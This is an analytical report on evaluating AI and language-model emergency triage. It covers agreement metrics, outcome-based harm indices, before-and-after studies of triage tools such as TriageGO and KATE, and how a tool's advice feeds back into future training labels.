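The plain model's kappa of 0.801 also shows how lenient the measure is, since that model was wrong about almost half the patients. *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) is a clearer example. Nurses there matched the answer key on 77.5% of written ESI cases. Their kappa was 0.72 without weights, 0.92 with quadratic weights and 0.79 with weights designed for triage. The quadratic-weighted kappa was high even though they misjudged 37.8% of the level-2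 cases, almost always by rating them as less urgent.

### What happened to the patients

For the second test, Wong and Wong sorted 226 patients into three tiers by what their records showed, after excluding ten who had left without being seen.

- **R1** (13 patients) covers very abnormal vital signs, depressed consciousness, emergency surgery or a similarly intensive treatment soon after arrival, and death in the department or during the hospital stay.
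- **R2** (117 patients) covers anyone else who was admitted or needed substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs, fluids or a nebulizer.
- **R3** (96 patients) covers everyone who had none of these.

The tiers are adapted from *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017), for which a panel of six specialists designed them as a proxy for true urgency. They use vital signs on arrival as well as outcomes, so a patient with abnormal vital signs can be in R1 even if treatment works quickly. This avoids some of the problems with labels based on death. But the experts and the model were also given those vital signs, so the two tests overlap. R2 has a different weakness, because a patient may need an intravenous drip or a hospital bed without needing it urgently.

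The system put 124 of the 130 patients in R1 and R2 into categories 1 to 3, a sensitivity of 95.4%. The original nurses did so for 117 (90.0%), and the plain model for 122 (93.8%). The difference between the system and the nurses comes from seven R2 patients whom the nurses had put in category 4 or 5. Patients in those categories typically waited about four hours at this hospital, compared with about half an hour in category 3. The system recognized low-risk patients about as well as the nurses did, putting 77 of the 96 R3 patients in categories 4 and 5, compared with the nurses' 78.

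### How much the harm index depends on its weights

Wong and Wong combined these errors into a weighted harm index:

harm per 100 patients = 100 × (5a + 2b + c) / N

Here a is the number of R1 patients placed in category 4 or 5, b is the number of R2 patients placed there, c is the number of R3 patients placed in categories 1 to 3, and N is the number of patients.

| Error | Weight | Original nurses | Plain model | Model with references |
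|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 patient in category 4 or 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 patient in category 4 or 5 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| R3 patient in categories 1 to 3 | 1 | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Weighted total | | 44 | 46 | 31 |
| Harm per 100 patients | | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

The weight of 5 had no effect, because nobody made that error. A weight of 500 would have given the same results.

The choice of 2 as the weight for an R2 patient left in category 4 or 5 determines whether the nurses or the plain model come second. With a weight of w, the nurses' total is 13w + 18 and the plain model's is 8w + 30, so the nurses do better only when w is below 2.4. A weight of 3 would be just as easy to defend, and the nurses would then come last.

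The system's lead over the nurses depends less on the choice of w. Its total, 6w + 19, is lower than theirs unless w is below 1/7, and few people would consider a false alarm seven times as bad as a four-hour wait for someone who needs admission.

However, the formula has no penalty for placing R2 patients in categories 1 and 2, although category 3 is the right place for them under the tiers. The published counts imply that the nurses placed 34 R2 patients in those two categories, the system 43 and the plain model 69. If each such placement added v penalty points, the nurses' total would be 44 + 34v and the system's 31 + 43v, so the nurses would have the lower total once v exceeded about 1.4. That penalty is probably too high, because giving priority to an R3 patient is a worse error and adds only 1 point. But even at v = 1, the system's lead would shrink from 13 points to 4.

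Wong and Wong's original abstract, submitted in August 2025, covers only agreement with the senior nurses, so they may have chosen the weights after they had the system's answers. That is another reason to try several sets of weights.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no single ratio between missed emergencies and needless referrals is correct, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different ones, so they recommend testing models over a range of ratios. They asked language models for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient. The answers implied a different ratio for each model. When the prompt stated a ratio, the more capable models generally moved towards it, though Claude models moved less than asked. Some of the plain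 model's false alarms in Hong Kong may therefore reflect an unstated preference for caution, which a sentence in the prompt could change.

### Too few severe cases

All three raters put every R1 patient in category 1 or 2, but there were only 13 R1 patients. A model that misses one in five such patients would have about a 5% chance of catching all 13. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of R1 patients, a study would need about 300 of them and no misses. At the Hong Kong rate, finding 300 would require expert review of more than 5,000 visits.

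The comparison between the system's harm scores and the nurses' is also uncertain. The system had the lower score for 14 patients and the higher score for 8, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Results from one hospital may not hold elsewhere. When Zachariasse and colleagues used the original tiers to grade nurses at three European hospitals, the share of R1 adults whom nurses rated as highly urgent ranged from 47% to 87%.

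A broader definition of a serious event would reduce the number of visits a study needs. *Modification and empirical characterisation of the Lund Outcome Set* tested a list of time-critical events on 624,909 visits to eight Swedish emergency departments. The list identified 54.7 patients per 1,000 visits, compared with 7.5 for death or intensive care alone. At those rates, a study that requires 300 events would need about 5,500 visits instead of 40,000. However, a longer list may include events for which speed matters less.

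### When the two tests favor different models

In Hong Kong the same system did best by both standards, but different models can lead on each. In the Thessaloniki study, Nedos and colleagues found that DeepSeek agreed better than Claude Sonnet 4 with physicians' ESI levels (kappa 0.47 against 0.40), while Claude was better at predicting admission (about 0.46 against 0.37). The models gave the ESI level and the admission forecast as separate answers, so the study did not quite test the same answer against both standards.

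An invented example shows how two models can rank in opposite orders when the same decisions are scored against expert judgment and against outcomes. Experts read the triage notes of 1,000 past patients and decide that 200 should have had priority. Fifty of the 1,000 had a critical event. Models A and B each give priority to 200 patients.

| Experts' verdict | Critical event | Patients | Given priority by A | Given priority by B |
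|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | yes | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| Priority | no | 160 | 150 | 105 |
| Can wait | yes | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Can wait | no | 790 | 20 | 50 |

Model A matches the experts' levels for 96.0% of patients, and model B for 88.8%. But A leaves 20 of the 50 critical patients waiting, while B leaves 5.

The agreement score doesn't reflect how serious A's errors are. A disagrees with the experts about only 40 patients, but 10 of those were critically ill people whom the experts had recognized. Another 10 critical patients count as agreements because the experts would have let them wait too. The count of missed critical patients leaves out 55 patients whom B would keep waiting but the experts would have seen first. None of the 55 had a critical event, but some may have been fine because staff treated them at once.

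### Which cases deserve a second look

Each decision can be judged right or wrong separately against the experts' verdict and the patient's outcome. It is right by outcome if the patient had a critical event and got priority, or had none and waited.

| By the experts | By the outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 800 | 779 |
| right | wrong | 160 | 109 |
| wrong | right | 10 | 61 |
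| wrong | wrong | 30 | 51 |

Decisions that are wrong by both standards are the most likely to be real mistakes, but the type of error matters more than the number. B made 51 such decisions to A's 30, but 50 of B's were false alarms, while 10 of A's left critical patients waiting. Reviewers should read every case where a critical patient was left waiting, and can sample the false alarms.

When the experts support a decision but the outcome contradicts it, the decision is usually ordinary caution, such as giving priority to someone with chest pain whose heart turns out to be healthy. The cases to review are the critical patients whom both the experts and the model would have left waiting, 10 for A and 4 for B. The note may have omitted a danger sign, the scale's rules may have a gap, or the patient may have become ill after triage.

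When the outcome supports the model against the experts, the model may have detected a real sign or been right by chance. Reviewers can read the records of B's 6 extra critical patients for a sign that the experts overlooked. They also need to check what treatment the 55 patients B left waiting received. If one of them was given epinephrine within minutes, B's decision was dangerous despite the good outcome.

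Reviewers should judge the triage note before they learn the outcome, since a danger looks more obvious once they know the patient died. Hospitals already use outcomes to choose which records to review. *Tracking Undertriage Can Help Prevent Medical Errors* (Kusterbeck, 2022) quotes Deena Berkowitz, an emergency physician at Children's National, as saying that under 10% of the cases flagged by current triggers reveal an error. Berkowitz and colleagues proposed a new trigger, which flags patients who were admitted after being given a low-acuity ESI level.

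A developer should not use a review of the model's disagreements with the experts to recalculate its score unless the review also covers a random sample of the other cases. Suppose reviewers recheck A's 40 disagreements and side with A on 20. Its agreement rises from 96% to 98%, and it could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 960 agreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that researchers typically advise against this practice, known as discrepancy analysis, because it gives biased estimates.

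### What a conflict leaves open

Some conflicts can be resolved for a group of patients even if they can't be resolved for any one patient. Of the 800 patients whom the experts would have let wait, B gave priority to 56, and 6 of those (11%) had a critical event, compared with 4 of the other 744 (0.5%). This difference shows that B detected a risk the experts missed.

The same reasoning fails for the 200 patients to whom the experts would have given priority. B would have left 56 of them waiting, and only one of those 56 had a critical event. But if staff treated most of these past patients promptly, the records don't show what would have happened had they waited, so the low count doesn't establish that the experts were needlessly cautious.

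Suppose a share s of the priority patients without a critical event avoided one only because of prompt care. Model A would then leave 20 + 10s endangered patients waiting and model B would leave 5 + 55s, assuming that s is the same for the patients each model left waiting. Model B is safer if s is below one-third, and model A is safer if s is above it. We can't calculate s from the experts' verdicts and the outcomes, even though both are fully known in this example. Estimating it would take a study like the one Chan and Gruber did at veterans' hospitals.

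## What changed when nurses used an AI triage tool?

After three US emergency departments gave their triage nurses a tool that predicts patient outcomes, the nurses recognized more of the patients who needed critical care and gave urgent levels to a smaller share of patients overall. The study had no control group, and no published study has compared nurses using such a tool with nurses using one trained on ESI levels.

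### Three departments, before and after

The tool was TriageGO, the commercial successor to e-triage. It recommends a level based on each patient's predicted risks. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, marks whether they agree, and then chooses which level to enter. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department began using the tool. Some of the figures below come from the later economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues.

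| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical care patients whom nurses put at level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency surgery patients whom nurses put at level 1 or 2 | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Median time from arrival to a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
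| Median length of visit | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care, nurses assigned 212 to levels 3 to 5 before the tool and 169 afterwards. They also assigned a smaller share of all patients to levels 1 and 2. This is better than Ashour and colleagues projected in their review of AI triage, where they estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses but 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

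The tool did not help nurses recognize patients who needed emergency surgery, one of the three outcomes it predicts. This may matter less than it seems, because many of these patients, like the young man with possible appendicitis, are stable and can wait a while for a scan.

The result on critical care shows that nurses' acuity levels moved closer to the outcomes the tool predicts, which are intensive care and death in hospital. Those outcomes are not the same as urgency. The level may also affect the outcome, since a physician who sees a level 2 on the chart may be more willing to send the patient to intensive care.

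The kinds of patient at each level changed too. *What if AI ran ER triage* (2025), a news article on the study, reports that older patients moved towards the urgent levels and younger ones away from them. Chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients, and shortness of breath among high-acuity ones. The ESI handbook puts chest pain that might come from the heart at level 2. A tool based on risk can instead learn that a 25-year-old with chest pain and normal vital signs rarely ends up in intensive care. That could spare many patients a long wait for a bed they don't need. To check that the change was safe, researchers would have to count how many low-acuity patients with chest pain had a heart attack, including after going home. The study used intensive care and deaths to judge the nurses' levels, but it did not establish whether patients fared better after the change.

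### Would the figures have changed anyway?

Levin and colleagues report that the departments introduced the tool in stages between May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023. If the first and last departments started on those dates, their "before" periods ran from about November to May and from October to April, and their "after" periods covered the following summer and early autumn. Those two departments would then largely be comparing winter with summer. Winter brings more respiratory infections and fuller hospitals, and the first of these winters was the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. Even without the tool, one would expect shorter visits and more patients with minor complaints in summer. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends could have affected their results.

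The nurses were very probably assigning levels differently in the second period, because a change in who came could explain only part of the shift to lower-acuity levels. The departments had 7,840 more visits in that period and 12,366 more patients at levels 4 and 5. Even if every additional visit had been for a minor complaint, more than 4,500 of the additional patients at those levels would be unexplained. The number of patients at level 3 fell by almost exactly that many.

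The effect on speed is less certain. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, or 15.6 minutes shorter after adjustment for measured differences between the periods, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. The news article also reports that patients bound for critical care got there more than two hours sooner. Patients in general reached a care area only four minutes sooner, so for better triage to explain the two-hour gain, it would have had to speed up much of the later care too. Free beds in intensive care could also explain the gain.

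The tool's manufacturer funded the study, and two of the researchers, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, helped develop the tool at Johns Hopkins and are entitled to royalties. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same rollout, lists three of its seven authors at Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company in the same corporate group as the tool's seller. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the researchers did publish the disappointing result on surgery. But researchers make many choices in a before-and-after study, such as which periods to compare and what to adjust for, so a repeat by an independent group would be valuable.

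### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the recommendations. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool would have done alone, and nurses who seldom agreed always did worse.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the tool. The first group's advantage must therefore come from the minority of patients for whom they overrode it. Suppose the tool is right about who needs priority for 850 of every 1,000 patients, and two nurses override it at different rates:

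| | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | – | – | – | 850 |
| Nurse who usually agrees | 50 | 35 | 15 | 870 |
| Nurse who often disagrees | 300 | 120 | 180 | 790 |

The second nurse corrects more of the tool's mistakes than the first, but makes more new mistakes than corrections. Requiring nurses to always follow the tool would help the second nurse's patients and harm the first's.

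The study gives some evidence that certain nurses know things that the tool doesn't account for. It doesn't show that agreeing with the tool more often makes a nurse better. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the first group may have had "greater clinical acumen" and so known when to trust the recommendation. Nor does the study show that the second group had poor judgment about urgency, because the handbook directs nurses to give a suicidal patient level 2, and a standard based on intensive care counts that as a false alarm.

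The nurses also saw the recommendation before they entered a level, so nobody knows what they would have chosen without it. A Mount Sinai study by Nover and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recording nurses' own predictions at triage, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine-learning model. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. This seems to conflict with Taylor and colleagues' finding about the best nurses, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Admission depends heavily on age and existing illness, which are in the record, while a patient's color or breathing may reveal more about whether they can safely wait an hour.

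### Did the tool pay for itself?

The 2026 economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues covers the same rollout but excludes the 2.2% of patients who left early. Revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods, as visits rose by 9.6%. The estimated gain in the hospital's operating margin is $12.6 million if 70% of the emergency department's costs stay the same however many patients come, because most of the new revenue is then profit. The estimate falls to $0.9 million if every visit costs the same average amount. The first assumption is more realistic for a department already staffed around the clock, but both estimates combine measured revenue with assumed costs.

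Either way, the calculation attributes all the extra visits to the tool, which is hard to justify. The adjusted estimate is that visits became 5% shorter, which leaves room for about 5% more patients, roughly half of the increase. A faster department could also gain visits if fewer patients left early, but the published counts imply that slightly more people did so in the second period (about 1,985) than in the first (about 1,940). Most of the growth must have come from more people arriving. Shorter waits may have attracted some of them, or let the departments accept more ambulances, but emergency visits were also recovering from the pandemic.

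Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics. Its parent company, Danaher, funded the evaluation and also owns Radiometer, which sells the tool.

### Tools trained on ESI levels

There is much less evidence from everyday use of KATE, whose makers trained it on expert-corrected ESI levels. UMass Memorial Medical Center in Massachusetts introduced it in February 2023, and Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program* describes how it works there. The nurse chooses a level first, and an alert appears only if KATE's level differs. The alert may point to something in the patient's history, such as a weakened immune system in someone with a fever, or to a typing error, such as a heart rate of 18. The nurse can then change the level or keep it.

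The hospital says its nurses' accuracy rose from 55% to 65%. Ken Shanahan, who directs its emergency nursing, later put their accuracy at 65 to 70% in TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. What those figures mean depends on how the correct acuity levels were decided. If KATE's levels were counted as correct, as in the study of heart patients that the ENA publicized, accuracy would rise whenever a nurse accepted an alert, even if the alert was wrong. The hospital was also running other improvement projects at the time.

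Shanahan says that before KATE, some nurses deliberately gave sick patients a less urgent level so that they would go to a rapid-treatment area, where a clinician would see them sooner. Those patients then filled the area for hours. A model trained on the uncorrected levels could have learned this habit. Shanahan says KATE's alerts have ended it.

Inspira Health, a group of four hospitals in New Jersey, reports that undertriage of high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9% after it adopted KATE in mid-2024. The figures come from *AI and triage redesign*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review based on a discussion that Mednition co-hosted. Inspira also created two new nursing roles, one for patient flow and one for resuscitation. The article gives no figure for overtriage, so the fall in undertriage might only mean that nurses were assigning urgent levels more readily.

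A randomized trial would provide stronger evidence than any of these reports. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes one that assigned 18,000 adults in Istanbul to triage with the ESI, the Manchester scale or an AI system from the company Infermedica. The reported odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI system than with the Manchester scale (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%). This result is hard to believe because such a narrow interval implies roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups, or about 4%, whereas only about 1% of patients in the Boston database died at any point in their hospital stay. The trial also compared one AI system with two manual scales, so it cannot show which target is better for training.

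A Kaiser Permanente project may provide firmer evidence. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes a tool that Dana Sax's team is developing for 21 departments. It will predict critical illness, admission and suitability for the fast track. The team plans to measure how quickly critically ill patients get care.

### When the tool's advice becomes the next label

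When nurses use a triage tool, the acuity levels they record partly reflect its recommendations. Several Johns Hopkins hospitals have already replaced their ESI process with a nurse's assessment combined with a tool's recommendation, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. A model later trained on those levels will learn to copy a mixture of the nurses' judgments and the tool's recommendations.

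Suppose a group of patients with similar records should all be at level 2, and nurses working alone put a share p of them there. The tool wrongly recommends level 3 for all of them. Nurses accept its advice for a share a of the patients and use their own judgment for the rest. Then

share recorded at level 2 = (1 − a) × p

If p is 60%, a model trained on the old levels outputs level 2, which is right. If nurses accept the tool's advice for half the patients, the share recorded as level 2 falls to 30%, and a model trained on the new levels outputs level 3. The new model is wrong whenever nurses accept the advice for more than one patient in six. The tool will also seem to have improved, because its agreement with the recorded levels on these patients rises from 40% to 70%, although it is still wrong about every one of them.

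Good advice from the tool also affects the recorded levels, so the new levels may well be better overall. But nobody can tell from the levels alone which parts came from the nurses, so researchers who combine data from several hospitals need to know when each one introduced a tool. In the three departments that Taylor and colleagues studied, a model that accurately copied the older levels would appear to overtriage if researchers graded it on the newer ones.

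Retraining on outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because a tool that works changes who gets prompt care. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk of needing intensive care if they wait, and prompt care removes three-quarters of that risk. If 40% of them were treated promptly before the tool was introduced, their recorded risk would be 5.6%. If the tool raises that share to 90%, their recorded risk falls to 2.6%. A developer who then retrains the tool and keeps a 5% cut-off for level 2 will move these patients to a less urgent level, and more of them will wait again.

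Hospitals can limit the damage by storing the nurse's first choice, the tool's recommendation and the final level separately. This is easier with KATE than with TriageGO, because KATE's nurses choose a level before seeing any alert. Even so, nurses who have seen hundreds of alerts may start to anticipate them. A hospital could also withhold the advice for a random 5% of visits and triage those patients as it did before it had the tool. In departments as busy as these three, about 4,500 visits in six months would then have levels free of the tool's direct influence. Those visits would also provide the control group that the original study lacked.
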